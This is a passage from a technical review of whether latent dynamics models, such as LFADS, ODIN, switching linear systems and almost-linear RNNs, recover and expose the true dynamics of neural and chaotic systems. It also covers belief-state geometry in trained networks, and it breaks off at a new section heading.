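Klushyn and colleagues' regressions test whether the latent state contains the true state. It could also contain a great deal that the true system lacks. Sedler, Versteeg and Pandarinath tested for this in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models* by running the regression in the opposite direction, from the true state to the learned one:

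state R² = 1 − (unexplained variance of the learned state) / (total variance of the learned state)

Suppose a learned state has four coordinates with equal variance. Three copy the true coordinates, and the fourth oscillates independently. A regression from the learned state to the true one would score 1, but the state R² is 0.75. State R² does not penalize missing coordinates, so a learned state that copied only one true coordinate would also score 1. State R² is therefore useful only alongside a measure of reconstruction.

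The main test used the Arneodo system, a mildly chaotic three-dimensional system based on a model of competing species. Sedler and colleagues converted its state into firing rates for ten simulated neurons, sampled spikes from those rates, and trained two kinds of model on the spikes. In both, an inference network set the starting state, the transition model ran forward with no further input, and a separate emission model converted each state into firing rates. This setup is close to LFADS without its inferred inputs.

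The models differed in their transitions. One used a GRU, in which the number of units sets both the dimension of the state and the complexity of its dynamics. The other used a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a network computes the state's rate of change. That network can be large even when the state is small. Here it had 128 hidden units.

The GRU needed about ten dimensions to reconstruct the firing rates as well as the differential equation did with three. Larger GRUs fitted well, but their state R² never exceeded 0.69, compared with 0.94 for the three-dimensional differential equation. So at least 31% of the variance in the GRU's state had no linear relationship to the true state. Both models separated transition from emission in the same way, so separation alone didn't prevent this unrelated variance.

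Some of this activity came from how the large GRUs started each sequence. Their fixed points attracted the state from many directions, so a sequence could begin far from the true path and drift towards it. Someone studying the learned dynamics might mistake the drift for part of the neural computation.

Sedler and colleagues also removed parts of the differential equation model to find out why it worked. In discrete time, its update is roughly

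z_t = z_{t-1} + 0.1 × network(z_{t-1})

Fits became much worse when they removed the direct copy of z_{t-1}, and worse by about the same amount when they replaced the two-layer network with a single layer. Training on gradually longer sequences helped a little, and continuous time made little difference. They reported only the accuracy of the firing rates for these versions, so the results help explain why small GRUs fit poorly, but not why large ones have extra activity.

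Choosing the model with the best fit would not always have helped. On the Lorenz system, which is also chaotic and three-dimensional, differential equation models with five or ten dimensions reconstructed the data better than the model with three.

### Emission models that ignore part of the state

Training can leave extra activity in the latent state if that activity has no effect on the output. *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* (Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues, 2023) attributes part of the problem to emission functions that aren't injective, which means different latent states can produce the same firing rates. A model can then use latent coordinates that don't affect the current firing rates to improve later predictions, even if nothing in the real system corresponds to those coordinates.

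In the study that introduced ODIN, linear emission models with ten latent dimensions had an average of 3.74 latent directions that affected the output, so about six had no effect. ODIN instead combines a neural differential equation with an approximately injective emission function. This function pads the latent vector with zeros until it has one entry per neuron, then transforms it in 20 small, approximately reversible steps. Every change in the latent state should therefore change the predicted firing rates.

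In a new simulation, each neuron's firing rate was a nonlinear function of the Arneodo state. With the correct three dimensions, the average state R² was 0.70 for a linear emission, 0.89 for an ordinary neural decoder and 0.93 for ODIN. The neural decoder's score fell quickly with added dimensions, while ODIN's stayed high. The linear emission's low score suggests that when an emission model is too simple to represent the true one, the transition model may learn false dynamics to compensate.

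An injective emission is suitable only if the observations at a single moment determine the whole state. That may be a reasonable assumption for a large population of neurons, but a single image of a pendulum doesn't show its velocity. With an injective emission, z_t couldn't include a velocity that left the image unchanged. The EKVAE needs a non-injective emission because its H is designed to leave the velocity out of the image.

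Versteeg and colleagues had no true state to compare against in recordings from a monkey reaching around obstacles, so they measured how well each model predicted the activity of 35 neurons from that of 137 others, in bits per spike. ODIN scored 0.333 with ten dimensions, ahead of a model with a linear emission and 25 dimensions (0.287) and a version of LFADS with ten (0.237). With 100 dimensions, the LFADS version scored higher than ODIN. A smaller state is easier to examine, but these scores don't show that the smaller state is correct.

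### Simulated computations and inferred inputs

Chaotic systems such as Arneodo have known equations, but they don't perform tasks or respond to a changing environment as neural circuits do. In *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026) train networks on tasks such as remembering signals or controlling an arm, simulate spikes from those networks, and test whether other models can recover the original dynamics. A 2025 preprint called the project the *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*.

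In one task, the network stores a memory in the timing of an oscillation relative to a reference signal. As LFADS models of this data grew larger, the R² for firing rates rose from 0.68 to 0.77, while the state R² fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Even with a state R² of 0.92, the latent states suggested the wrong mechanism, in which the network stored the memory in average firing rates. Choosing the model that best reconstructed the firing rates would therefore have favoured the more misleading latent states.

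A model that also infers its external inputs can get the dynamics wrong even if its latent states are correct. Suppose a circuit stores whether the last pulse was positive or negative. Its dynamics have two stable states, and each pulse moves it into one of them. A model without memory could produce the same activity by inferring an input that stays on until the next pulse. Its latent states would match the circuit's exactly, but the memory would be in the inferred input instead of the dynamics. Versteeg and colleagues call this dynamical misattribution, and it can't be detected from the observations alone.

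The toolkit's cycle-consistency metric checks for latent activity that barely affects the output, and it doesn't require the true latent states. It measures how well the model's latent states can be reconstructed from its own predicted firing rates, so a low score reveals such activity. A high score doesn't guarantee that the states are correct, since a feature absent from the true system can still have a small effect on the rates.

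### Unrecorded parts of the system

A fitted model can also have the wrong mechanism because experiments usually record only some of the neurons in a circuit. Suppose an unrecorded neuron's activity falls by 10% at each step, and a recorded neuron copies it one step later. The recorded neuron's activity then also falls by 10% per step, so a model of that neuron alone can fit it perfectly with x_t = 0.9 x_{t-1}. This equation implies that the recorded neuron sustains its own activity, although it has no memory and only copies its input.

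*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that latent dynamics inferred from a very sparse sample of neurons can be far from the true ones. This holds even in an idealised case where the researcher knows the system's equations and how each recorded neuron relates to the latent state. Making the error small requires large recordings.

Missing channels can also undermine proofs that the data determine the latent state. When Tolle and colleagues stimulated a person's brain, the current distorted recordings from the stimulated sites, so they excluded those recordings. They point out that an emission function that is injective with all channels may not be injective when some are missing. For example, if only one electrode responds to a latent coordinate, removing that electrode hides the coordinate.

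### Accurate states with inaccurate dynamics

Recovering the true state at each moment doesn't guarantee the right rule for how it changes. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) tested this on the standard equations for electrical signals in a squid's nerve fibre. The equations include three hidden variables, called gates, which control the flow of sodium and potassium. Zang and colleagues trained models on simulated current and voltage, but not on the gates. After training, they fitted a function to decode the gates from the latent state and voltage, then used the chain rule to convert the model's latent dynamics into rates of change for the gates.

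The results below are for the fastest gate, in simulations where the experimenter sets the voltage:

| Latent dimensions | R² for the gate's value | R² for its rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.271 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.994 | 0.109 |

Part of the explanation is that small errors in a fast variable cause large errors in its rate of change. The gate's equation contributes an error of −e/τ, where e is the error in the decoded value and τ is the gate's response time. If e is 0.01, the size of this error is 0.1 per millisecond when τ is 0.1 ms, but only 0.002 per millisecond when τ is 5 ms. The fitted dynamics contribute a separate error, which can add to this one or partly cancel it.

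The accuracy for the gate's value is also less impressive than it seems, because the voltage alone predicted it with an R² of 0.976. The latent state still reduced the remaining error by about 67% to 77%. The test seems sound, because when Zang and colleagues applied it to transformed versions of the true equations, the R² for the rate of change was 0.995 or 0.970.

### Checks without a known true state

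Most of these tests require a simulation. With real data, researchers can still check whether a model's forecasts remain accurate without new observations. In the pendulum experiment, the two deep Kalman smoothers whose ELBOs differed by 0.1 had prediction errors that differed ninefold. The forecast must not use later measurements. In simulations where the voltage was free to vary, Zang and colleagues decoded the fastest gate with an R² of 0.894 when they supplied the actual voltage, but only 0.410 when they used the voltage predicted by the three-dimensional model.

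In a chaotic system, tiny errors in the starting state soon make even a correct model's forecasts diverge from the data. Researchers can compare long-run properties, such as the overall distribution of activity, rather than individual forecasts. The toolkit includes a measure for this, but it is likely to miss latent activity that doesn't affect the output.

Comparing runs from several random seeds also helps, but matching prediction errors are not enough to show that the latent state contains the dynamics. Zang and colleagues' three-dimensional models had almost identical prediction errors across five seeds (0.4546 ± 0.0004), but the gates decoded from these models had an average R² of only 0.378 on new kinds of experiment, compared with 0.806 for five-dimensional models.

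Perturbations can expose errors that ordinary data don't reveal. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes models of a simulated zebrafish brain in which one group of neurons drives another. A model without structural constraints largely missed this connection and relied on false feedback within the second group. When the researchers pushed the system into an extreme state, the model oscillated and returned to normal at the wrong rate. A second model, given which connections existed between the groups but not their strengths, closely followed the true response.

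Zang and colleagues also compared two models that learn equations for a latent state, one with the experimenter's command as an input and one without it. Both models recovered the gates about equally well in new kinds of experiment (R² of 0.735 with the command and 0.740 without it). But when the experimenter controlled the voltage, the R² for the rate of change was 0.628 with the command and −0.124 without it, which is worse than always predicting the average.

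A perturbation would also show which model is correct in the example of the neuron that copies an unrecorded one. If an experimenter briefly stimulated the recorded neuron, the incorrect model would predict that 90% of the extra activity remained at the next step, whereas none would remain in the real circuit.

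## Whether a learned transition function can be read

If a model passes all these checks, its latent state matches the real one and its transition function is accurate. Premise 5 of the six-premise argument is that a person can then read that function. A GRU with 64 units has more than 12,000 recurrent weights, and nobody can predict its next state just by looking at them. Researchers can instead analyse the trained function's behaviour, or restrict its form before training to a few simple pieces.

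### Fixed points and eigenvalues

Analysis after training usually starts from the fixed points. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, used these points, along with slow points where the state barely changes, to work out how trained recurrent networks perform their tasks. An invented rule with two coordinates, a and b, shows the steps:

a_t = 1.2 a_{t-1} − 0.2 a_{t-1}³

b_t = 0.3 a_{t-1} + 0.5 b_{t-1}

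Setting the new state equal to the old one gives three fixed points: (−1, −0.6), (0, 0) and (1, 0.6). The Jacobian, or matrix of slopes, at each point has the rows (1.2 − 0.6a², 0) and (0.3, 0.5). Because its upper-right entry is zero, its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, 1.2 − 0.6a² and 0.5.

| Fixed point | Eigenvalues | Behaviour nearby |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.2 and 0.5 | Grows in one direction and shrinks in another (a saddle) |
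| (1, 0.6) and (−1, −0.6) | 0.6 and 0.5 | Returns to the fixed point |

Each step multiplies a small displacement along an eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue. The Jacobian approximation moves (1.1, 0.6) to (1.06, 0.63), and the full rule moves it to (1.054, 0.63). *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) converts an eigenvalue λ into a time constant of 1 / |ln |λ|| steps. A displacement with an eigenvalue of 0.6 shrinks to about a third of its size in two steps, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.99 takes about 100 steps to shrink that much.

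A pair of complex eigenvalues means that the state rotates. For example, 0.9 ± 0.3i has a magnitude of 0.95 and an angle of 18 degrees, so the state spirals inwards and completes a turn in about 20 steps.

This system is a one-bit memory. It settles at one of two stable points, and an input that pushes a from −1 to above 0 flips the stored value. This summary of the rule is useful and doesn't require names for a and b, because a fixed point's stability and eigenvalues are the same in every smooth coordinate system.

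However, the summary is only local. If a starts at 3, the rule takes it to −1.8 and then to −0.99, so the state ends up at the stable point further from where it began. A reader would not expect this from the table.

### Finding the points in a trained network

A trained network's fixed points can rarely be solved for by hand, so researchers search for them numerically. They choose a starting state z and adjust it to reduce ‖z − F(z)‖², the squared distance the state moves in one step. The search can stop in many different places, so *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) describes starting it from 10,000 states that the network visited during testing. Even this many starts don't guarantee finding every fixed point.

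*Opening the Black Box* demonstrates the method on three networks: a three-bit memory, a generator of sine waves whose frequency depends on the input, and a network that averages its last two inputs. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) applied the method to networks that classify users' requests and found both stable points and saddles.

Inputs make fixed-point analysis harder because each constant input has its own fixed points. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* recommends finding the fixed points under a constant input, analysing the linear behaviour around them, and only then examining how changing inputs alter that behaviour. In the State Space LSTM, the LSTM's input is the latest topic, so with 500 topics an analyst would need to find up to 500 sets of fixed points. The topic also normally changes long before the LSTM settles at any of these points.

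### Switching between linear rules

The alternative is to build the transition from linear rules, which a reader can analyse exactly. Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, gave each step a regime k_t, one of K, as well as a continuous latent state z_t. Each regime has its own linear rule, and a linear emission model produces the observations:

z_t = A_{k_t} z_{t-1} + b_{k_t} + noise,  x_t = C z_t + d + noise

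The regime depends on the previous regime and on the position of the latent state:

ν_t = R_{k_{t-1}} z_{t-1} + r_{k_{t-1}}

P(k_t = j) = σ(ν_{t,j}) × ∏_{i<j} (1 − σ(ν_{t,i}))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula assigns probabilities to the regimes in order. Regime 1 gets σ(ν_{t,1}), regime 2 gets a share of what is left, and so on until the last regime gets the remainder. As before, "recurrent" refers to the effect of z_{t-1} on the regime. Together, k_t and z_t pass the emission, memory and feedback tests.

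A thermostat makes a simple example. Let z be the room temperature, with two regimes:

- Heating: z_t = 0.9 z_{t-1} + 2.5, which has a fixed point at 25 °C.
- Idle: z_t = 0.9 z_{t-1} + 1, which has a fixed point at 10 °C.

Suppose the probability of heating at the next step is σ(84 − 4z) if the boiler is on and σ(76 − 4z) if it is off. The boiler will probably stay on below 21 °C if it is already on, and stay off above 19 °C if it is already off. The room therefore cycles between about 19 and 21 °C indefinitely. Each rule on its own would bring the temperature to rest at a fixed point, but the room never reaches either one. A reader needs the switching rule as well as the eigenvalues to understand the system, but here both fit on a few lines.

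An older switching model would leave out the effect of temperature on the boiler. It could still label the heating periods correctly in recorded data, but in new data it generated, the boiler would switch off at random moments.

Linderman and colleagues showed this difference on simulated data in which a point moved around an oval track. The true system had two latent dimensions and four regimes, and the model received ten noisy readings at each of 10,000 steps. It recovered the four regimes and a rotated version of the track. The rotation was expected because the data alone don't determine the latent axes, though the conditions of Balsells-Rodas and colleagues are one way to fix them. The older model also recovered the regimes, but the paths it generated looked nothing like the track.

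The new model then learned the Lorenz system from 100 binary signals. Two regimes, one for each lobe that the system circles, were enough to generate similar paths. Linderman and colleagues report both results as plots, without accuracy scores.

For real data, Linderman and colleagues used the movements of five Miami Heat basketball players during one game, a total of 256,103 time steps. The model had 30 regimes and treated the players' positions as the state, with no hidden z_t. They named five hand-picked regimes, including a drive towards the hoop that LeBron James used most. Any one regime is easy to draw as a field of arrows on the court, but the complete rule contains 267 numbers, not counting the noise terms, and a reader would have to combine them to predict a player's path.

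The model cannot represent nonlinear dynamics within a regime or curved boundaries between regimes, so it needs more regimes to approximate either. Xu and Chen's concern about needless switching also applies, because the latent state influences every change of regime.

### Low-rank networks

A recurrent network can have many units but few underlying dimensions. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, fitted networks of this kind as state space models:

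z_t = a z_{t-1} + L φ(M z_{t-1}) + noise,  x_t ~ p(x; G(z_t))

Suppose the network has 100 units and z_t has two coordinates. The number of coordinates is the network's rank. The 100 × 2 matrix M gives each unit's activity from z_t, the simple nonlinear function φ transforms each activity, and the 2 × 100 matrix L combines the results into the next latent state. The model passes all three tests because the dynamics and the observation's distribution depend only on z_t.

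If φ is piecewise linear, fixed points can be found exactly. The most common choice is the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each unit is either on or off, and each combination defines a region in which the whole rule is linear. An analyst can solve one linear equation per region and check whether the solution lies in that region. With 100 units there are 2^100 combinations, about 10^30, so checking them all is impossible in practice.

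Pals and colleagues proved that a low-rank network can reach only a small fraction of these regions. With two latent dimensions, each unit's switching point is a straight line across a plane, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions. In general, n units and rank R give at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, R)

regions, where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r units from n. For a fixed rank, this grows as a power of n instead of exponentially. Pals and colleagues tested the method on a network that had learned to remember one of eight angles. It found all 17 fixed points, while an approximate search that solved the same number of equations usually missed some.

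They also fitted their model to a minute of electrical recordings from 64 electrodes on a person's scalp. It matched the frequencies in the data as well as the previous best method did (an error of 0.11 for both), with three latent dimensions instead of 16 and 3,920 trainable parameters instead of 17,952. In recordings from a rat's hippocampus, a brain area involved in navigation, the latent state of a rank-4 model predicted the animal's position with an R² of 0.79, although training had used only the neurons' spikes.

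The earlier 16-dimensional model was deterministic, so its dynamics had to produce all the variation in the recordings. Pals and colleagues suggest that simple dynamics with random transitions explain the data as well as complex deterministic chaos does. If so, the three-dimensional rule is easier to read partly because it treats some of the variation as noise instead of explaining it. That is right if the brain activity really is noisy at this level, but a good match to the frequencies can't establish that it is.

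The method also loses its advantage as the rank rises. A network of 100 units can have at most 166,751 regions at rank 3, but the limit exceeds 10^15 at rank 12, which Pals and colleagues used for longer recordings that included periods of rest.

### Almost-linear networks

Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, limit the number of regions more directly. In their network, only P of the coordinates pass through a ReLU:

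z_t = A z_{t-1} + W φ_P(z_{t-1}) + h

With P = 2, the network has at most four linear regions, however many linear coordinates it has. The emission model simply takes the first few coordinates of z_t as the predicted observations. During training, observed values replace these coordinates at regular intervals so that the model's predictions stay close to the data. After training, the model runs without these replacements.

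A reader can label each region with a letter and write the network's path as a string. Brenner and colleagues prove that if the network stays bounded and no region has an eigenvalue of size exactly 1, the string shows how the network behaves. It ends in one repeated letter if the state settles at a fixed point, ends in a repeated block if the state settles into a cycle, and never becomes periodic if the motion is irregular.

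Few regions were enough to capture the main structure of four systems:

| System | ReLU units | Linear regions used |
|---|---|---|
| Rössler (simulated, chaotic) | 1 | 2 |
| Lorenz (simulated, chaotic) | 2 | 3 |
| Human heartbeat (ECG) | 2 | 3 |
| Human brain scans (fMRI), one person | 3 | 8 |

For the two simulated systems, these match minimal descriptions that mathematicians had built by hand. The Lorenz network has an unstable spiral in each lobe and a saddle between them that sends the state to one side or the other. The map of possible moves between regions was identical across 20 training runs, whereas a standard piecewise-linear network divided the space differently from run to run. This is good evidence for premises 4 and 5, at least for these two systems.

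The heartbeat model reproduced how quickly nearby paths diverge (1.96 per second, compared with 2.19 in the data). One of its regions coincided with the Q wave, the small dip before the main spike of each beat. In the brain-scan model, the fixed point of the most visited region lies outside it, in the second most visited region. The state moves towards that point, enters the second region and then spirals away.

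Another test used brain scans from people doing three kinds of task. The four regions of a smaller model often lined up with the task stages, and the average accuracy in classifying the stages was 78%. However, the model was trained with the stage labels, and its state was reset to the data every seven steps because two ReLU units were too few to reproduce the long-run activity.

In *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, Brenner and Koppe (2026) extended the approach to other sequence tasks. They report that operations such as gating and rule-based integration emerged in networks with mostly linear dynamics.

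### How few regions are possible

The number of fixed points limits how far a designer can simplify a piecewise-linear rule. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, point out that a linear rule has at most one isolated fixed point, so a system with Q such points needs at least Q regions. The one-bit memory above has three fixed points, so it needs at least three regions. The Lorenz network has three regions, one for each of its fixed points, which is the fewest possible.

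A network large enough to represent the simplest rule may still fail to learn it. Tamura and Tanaka trained small almost-linear networks directly on four chaotic systems, with 30 random seeds each. They compared this with a method that trains a network with ten ReLU units, makes some of the units linear without merging regions that contain different fixed points, and retrains the network. The last column shows how often the retrained models' fixed points were in the right places.

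| System | Fixed points | Direct training finds a minimal model | Reduction finds a minimal model | Fixed points correctly placed after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chua, 3 scrolls | 5 | 23% | 82% | 99% |
| Chua, 4 scrolls | 7 | 3% | 49% | 96% |
| Chua, 5 scrolls | 9 | 3% | 8% | 81% |
| Dadras | 5 | 0% | 15% | 22% |

Reduction helped in every case, but success fell sharply as the Chua system gained fixed points. Most of the Dadras system's true fixed points had no match in the reduced models, so simplicity is a poor basis for judging a model. The larger networks had also misplaced some of those points.

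The reduced models were generally less accurate than the larger networks. On two-bit and three-bit memory tasks, reduction raised the success rate from 48% to 92% and from 29% to 78%, respectively. The minimal models had the stable memory states in the right places, but only 55% and 41% of the saddles between them.

### A line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus

A readable rule can still be misleading, as the link between ice cream and painting in Zaheer and colleagues' topic graph suggested. Research on aggression in mice provides the best practical evidence that reading a transition function can reveal a real mechanism.

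Nair, Karigo and colleagues (2023), in *An approximate line attractor in the hypothalamus encodes an aggressive state*, recorded neurons in two areas of the hypothalamus while male mice interacted with other mice. They fitted recurrent switching linear models to the activity without labels for the mice's behavior. In the area linked to aggression, one latent dimension had a time constant of more than 50 seconds, while activity in other directions died away much faster. The state could therefore settle almost anywhere along a line, a pattern called an approximate line attractor.

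The state moved along this line as the encounter escalated towards attack, so Nair and colleagues interpret position on the line as the intensity of an aggressive state. Mice with longer time constants were more aggressive. The researchers recorded the other area, which is linked to mating, during mating and found no such line.

A time constant this long is hard to read accurately from a fitted matrix. If each step lasts 0.1 seconds, a time constant of 50 seconds corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.998, and an eigenvalue of 0.996 would halve it. Dynamical misattribution is also a problem, because the other mouse stays in the cage, and steady input from its smell or movements could keep the neurons active even if the circuit itself had no memory.

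Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. They found similar dynamics in head-fixed mice that watched other mice fight. Holding the mice's heads still let the researchers see individual neurons under a microscope, use the fitted model to identify those that contributed to the slow dimension, and activate chosen neurons with patterned light.

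The model predicts that the effect of a pulse depends on which neurons receive it. A pulse along the line should leave the state in a new position, so that repeated pulses add up, while a pulse in another direction should fade quickly. Both predictions were correct. Stimulating single cells also showed that the neurons contributing to the line were selectively connected to one another, and that these connections were stronger in mice with more stable line attractors.

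This experiment meets the intervention standard better than any other example here, because the researchers changed the real system as the model's state suggested and saw the predicted effect. The effects of brief artificial pulses persisted, which a steady outside input can't easily explain. But a mouse with its head held still can't attack, so the experiment tested the neural dynamics, not whether pushing neural activity along the line makes a mouse more aggressive. It also tested one slow direction, which doesn't depend on whether the model has the right number of regimes.

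### Too many pieces

These successes involve few dimensions and few regions, but more complicated systems need more of both. *The Dynamic-Probabilistic Consistency Gap in Chaotic Surrogate Modeling* (2026) uses an almost-linear network for Lorenz-96, a chaotic system with 20 observed variables. The network has 100 latent coordinates and 50 ReLU units, which allow up to 2^50 (about 10^15) regions. A trained network visits far fewer, but even a few hundred would be hard to follow.

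A learned transition function can be hard to read even when it has few parameters. *AlgZoo: uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters* presents ReLU recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. An analyst can write down the linear rule that such a network applies in any region of its input space, but that doesn't explain how the rules combine to solve the task.

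Brenner and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot tell for certain whether a model of real data has reached the minimum number of regions, and that some systems may not have such a simple description. All these studies use the number of regions, dimensions or fixed points as a proxy for readability. A direct test would be Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, in which people would predict the model's next state.

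### Boundaries that the system lacks

A piecewise-linear model always has boundaries between regions, even if the real system changes smoothly. The Rössler equations, for example, contain one nonlinear term and no boundaries. Brenner and colleagues' simplest model of this system has two regions. Their model with ten ReLU units fit the shape of the system's path almost perfectly, but it used 45 regions, four of which covered 80% of the data. The number of regions therefore depends on how accurate the researcher wants the model to be, and it would be a mistake to report either count as the system's number of regimes.

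The same problem appears across methods with the Lorenz system, which Linderman and colleagues' model divides into two regimes and Brenner and colleagues' into three. The third regime contains the saddle between the lobes, and a model with two linear regimes can't have all three of the system's fixed points. Someone who read only the two-regime model would learn where the system circles but not what sends it from one lobe to the other.

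The boundaries can also distort the dynamics. Brenner and colleagues note that the rule changes abruptly at a boundary in most switching models but is continuous there in a ReLU network. Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues (2024) warn in *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* that recurrent switching models can produce artificial oscillations near boundaries and give no measure of uncertainty about the dynamics. Their own model blends smoothly from one linear rule to the next and estimates how certain each part of the rule is. It also found an approximate line attractor in hypothalamic recordings related to aggression, so that finding doesn't seem to depend on the original model's sharp boundaries.

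## Whether ordinary recurrent networks can be read without the separation

Sussillo and Barak developed fixed-point analysis for ordinary recurrent networks, which have no separate emission model. Premise 6 of the argument is that such networks still lack what the separation is supposed to provide: a state that people can name and recover, an update rule they can read, and predictable effects when they change the state. Experiments on small networks now contradict much of this premise, although in most of them the researchers already knew what process generated the data.

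### Fitting a Markov model to an LSTM

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016) made an early attempt in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*. They trained LSTMs to predict text one character at a time, then fitted a hidden Markov model with 20 states to the LSTM's state vectors, treating each vector as an observation. This leaves the LSTM unchanged.

They also built hybrids in the opposite order, first training a hidden Markov model on the text and then feeding its state probabilities into the output layer of a small LSTM. The LSTM only had to fill the gaps in the Markov model's predictions. The table gives the average log-probability of the next character in held-out text, so higher is better.

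| Model | Penn Treebank | Shakespeare | Linux source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model of LSTM states, 20 states | −2.58 | −2.74 | −2.74 |
| Markov model of the text, 20 states | −2.28 | −2.50 | −2.55 |
| LSTM, 5 units | −2.22 | −2.41 | −2.54 |
| Hybrid, 5 units and 20 Markov states | −2.06 | −2.26 | −2.25 |
| LSTM, 10 units | −1.99 | −2.23 | −2.17 |
| LSTM, 20 units | −1.72 | −2.03 | −1.88 |
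| Hybrid, 20 units and 20 Markov states | −1.71 | −2.02 | −1.85 |

The Markov model of the LSTM's states predicted worse than one trained directly on the text. It must have lost much of the information that made the LSTM a good predictor, so someone reading its 20 states would learn only part of what the LSTM does.

The hybrids beat LSTMs with the same number of units, but they had more parameters, and their advantage almost disappeared as the LSTM grew. On all three data sets, a plain LSTM with 10 units did better than the hybrid with 5, which had a similar number of parameters. A version that trained both parts together did worse than a plain LSTM of the same size.

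Krakovna and Doshi-Velez coloured the text by state to see what the states tracked. In Shakespeare, one Markov state marked spaces, another punctuation and the ends of words, and a third some vowels. In the Linux code, the Markov states separated comments and indentation from other spaces, while clusters of LSTM states distinguished opening from closing brackets. These features are recognisable, but the researchers named them by eye and didn't test whether changing a state changed the predictions in the way they would expect from its name. The hybrid also fails the emission test, because its LSTM feeds the output without going through the Markov states.

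### What a predictor has to remember

In theory, a recurrent network's state should contain more than information about brackets and spaces. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does. The posterior over a hidden Markov model's states is one such summary. The state of a recurrent network that predicts as well as possible must be another, because the past can affect later predictions only through that state.

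*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows why this holds even when training scores only the next symbol. A process emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle and sees 01 can work out that the random bit comes next. After 10, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The chance of a 0 is therefore one half in both cases.

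If a 0 follows 01, it is the random bit, so the next symbol must be 0. If a 0 follows 10, it is the fixed 0, so the next symbol must be 1. A network with the same state after 01 and 10 would make the same prediction in both cases and be wrong in at least one. To predict correctly, a network must distinguish the two histories before the difference affects the next symbol.

This argument concerns what information the state contains, not how the state encodes it. A network could transform the posterior in any reversible way and still predict perfectly. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that solves a prediction task perfectly without encoding the beliefs linearly. A state can also contain details that make no difference to the future. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data, so good prediction doesn't identify a unique set of hidden causes. Even for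 the smallest model, the beliefs are unique only up to a linear transformation, the same ambiguity as in the river example.

### Beliefs in trained networks

Whether trained networks encode beliefs in a simple format is therefore an empirical question. Shai and colleagues tested this with a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three letters. The process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. Each state emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

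The exact belief after any sequence follows from the same kind of update as in the two-state machine. It consists of three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer, which is not recurrent, to predict the next letter. They fitted a linear regression from 64 of its internal activations to the exact beliefs. The regression reproduced the fractal, including on sequences left out of the fit. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences and refitted the regression, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses a similar shuffling test to check that its regression can't fit just any target.

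A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. An observer can hold 36 different beliefs about its hidden state, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations of these beliefs matched the distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. The network had therefore kept information it didn't need for predicting the next bit, as the theory requires.

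Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, extended the test to recurrent networks. They trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs and transformers, each with four layers of 64 units, on sequences of eight symbols. They then fitted a single linear map with a constant term from all 256 activations to the exact belief. For LSTMs and transformers, the similarities between pairs of decoded beliefs matched the true ones with an R² of 0.99 to 1.00. Simple recurrent networks and GRUs also learned the correct geometry, whereas networks with random weights gave poor fits.

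This is strong evidence against premise 6, because a linear map can extract the posterior from these networks' states even though they have no latent variable or emission model.

The result is less helpful for naming hidden states, because some of the processes have no finite hidden Markov model. A single quantum bit can generate one of them, but an ordinary Markov model would need infinitely many states. The networks still learned the compact description of a few numbers. For such a process, the network's state summarises possible futures, but there is no finite list of hidden states for a person to name.

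The regression also needs the exact beliefs as targets, so researchers must already know the process. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that their processes had only three to five hidden states, and that they didn't test how the network updates its beliefs. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moves closer to ordinary language by hiding in the text a variable whose eight states form a ring. The ring was present in the average activations for each state, but not in the two directions in which activations varied most, so someone who didn't know about it could easily have missed it in a standard plot.

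False discoveries are also a risk. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches large language models for groups of features that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. It warns that features can form such a shape by covering different parts of a shared variable, without encoding a mixture of beliefs. Only one group had support from both prediction and intervention tests.

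### Decoding a belief and changing it

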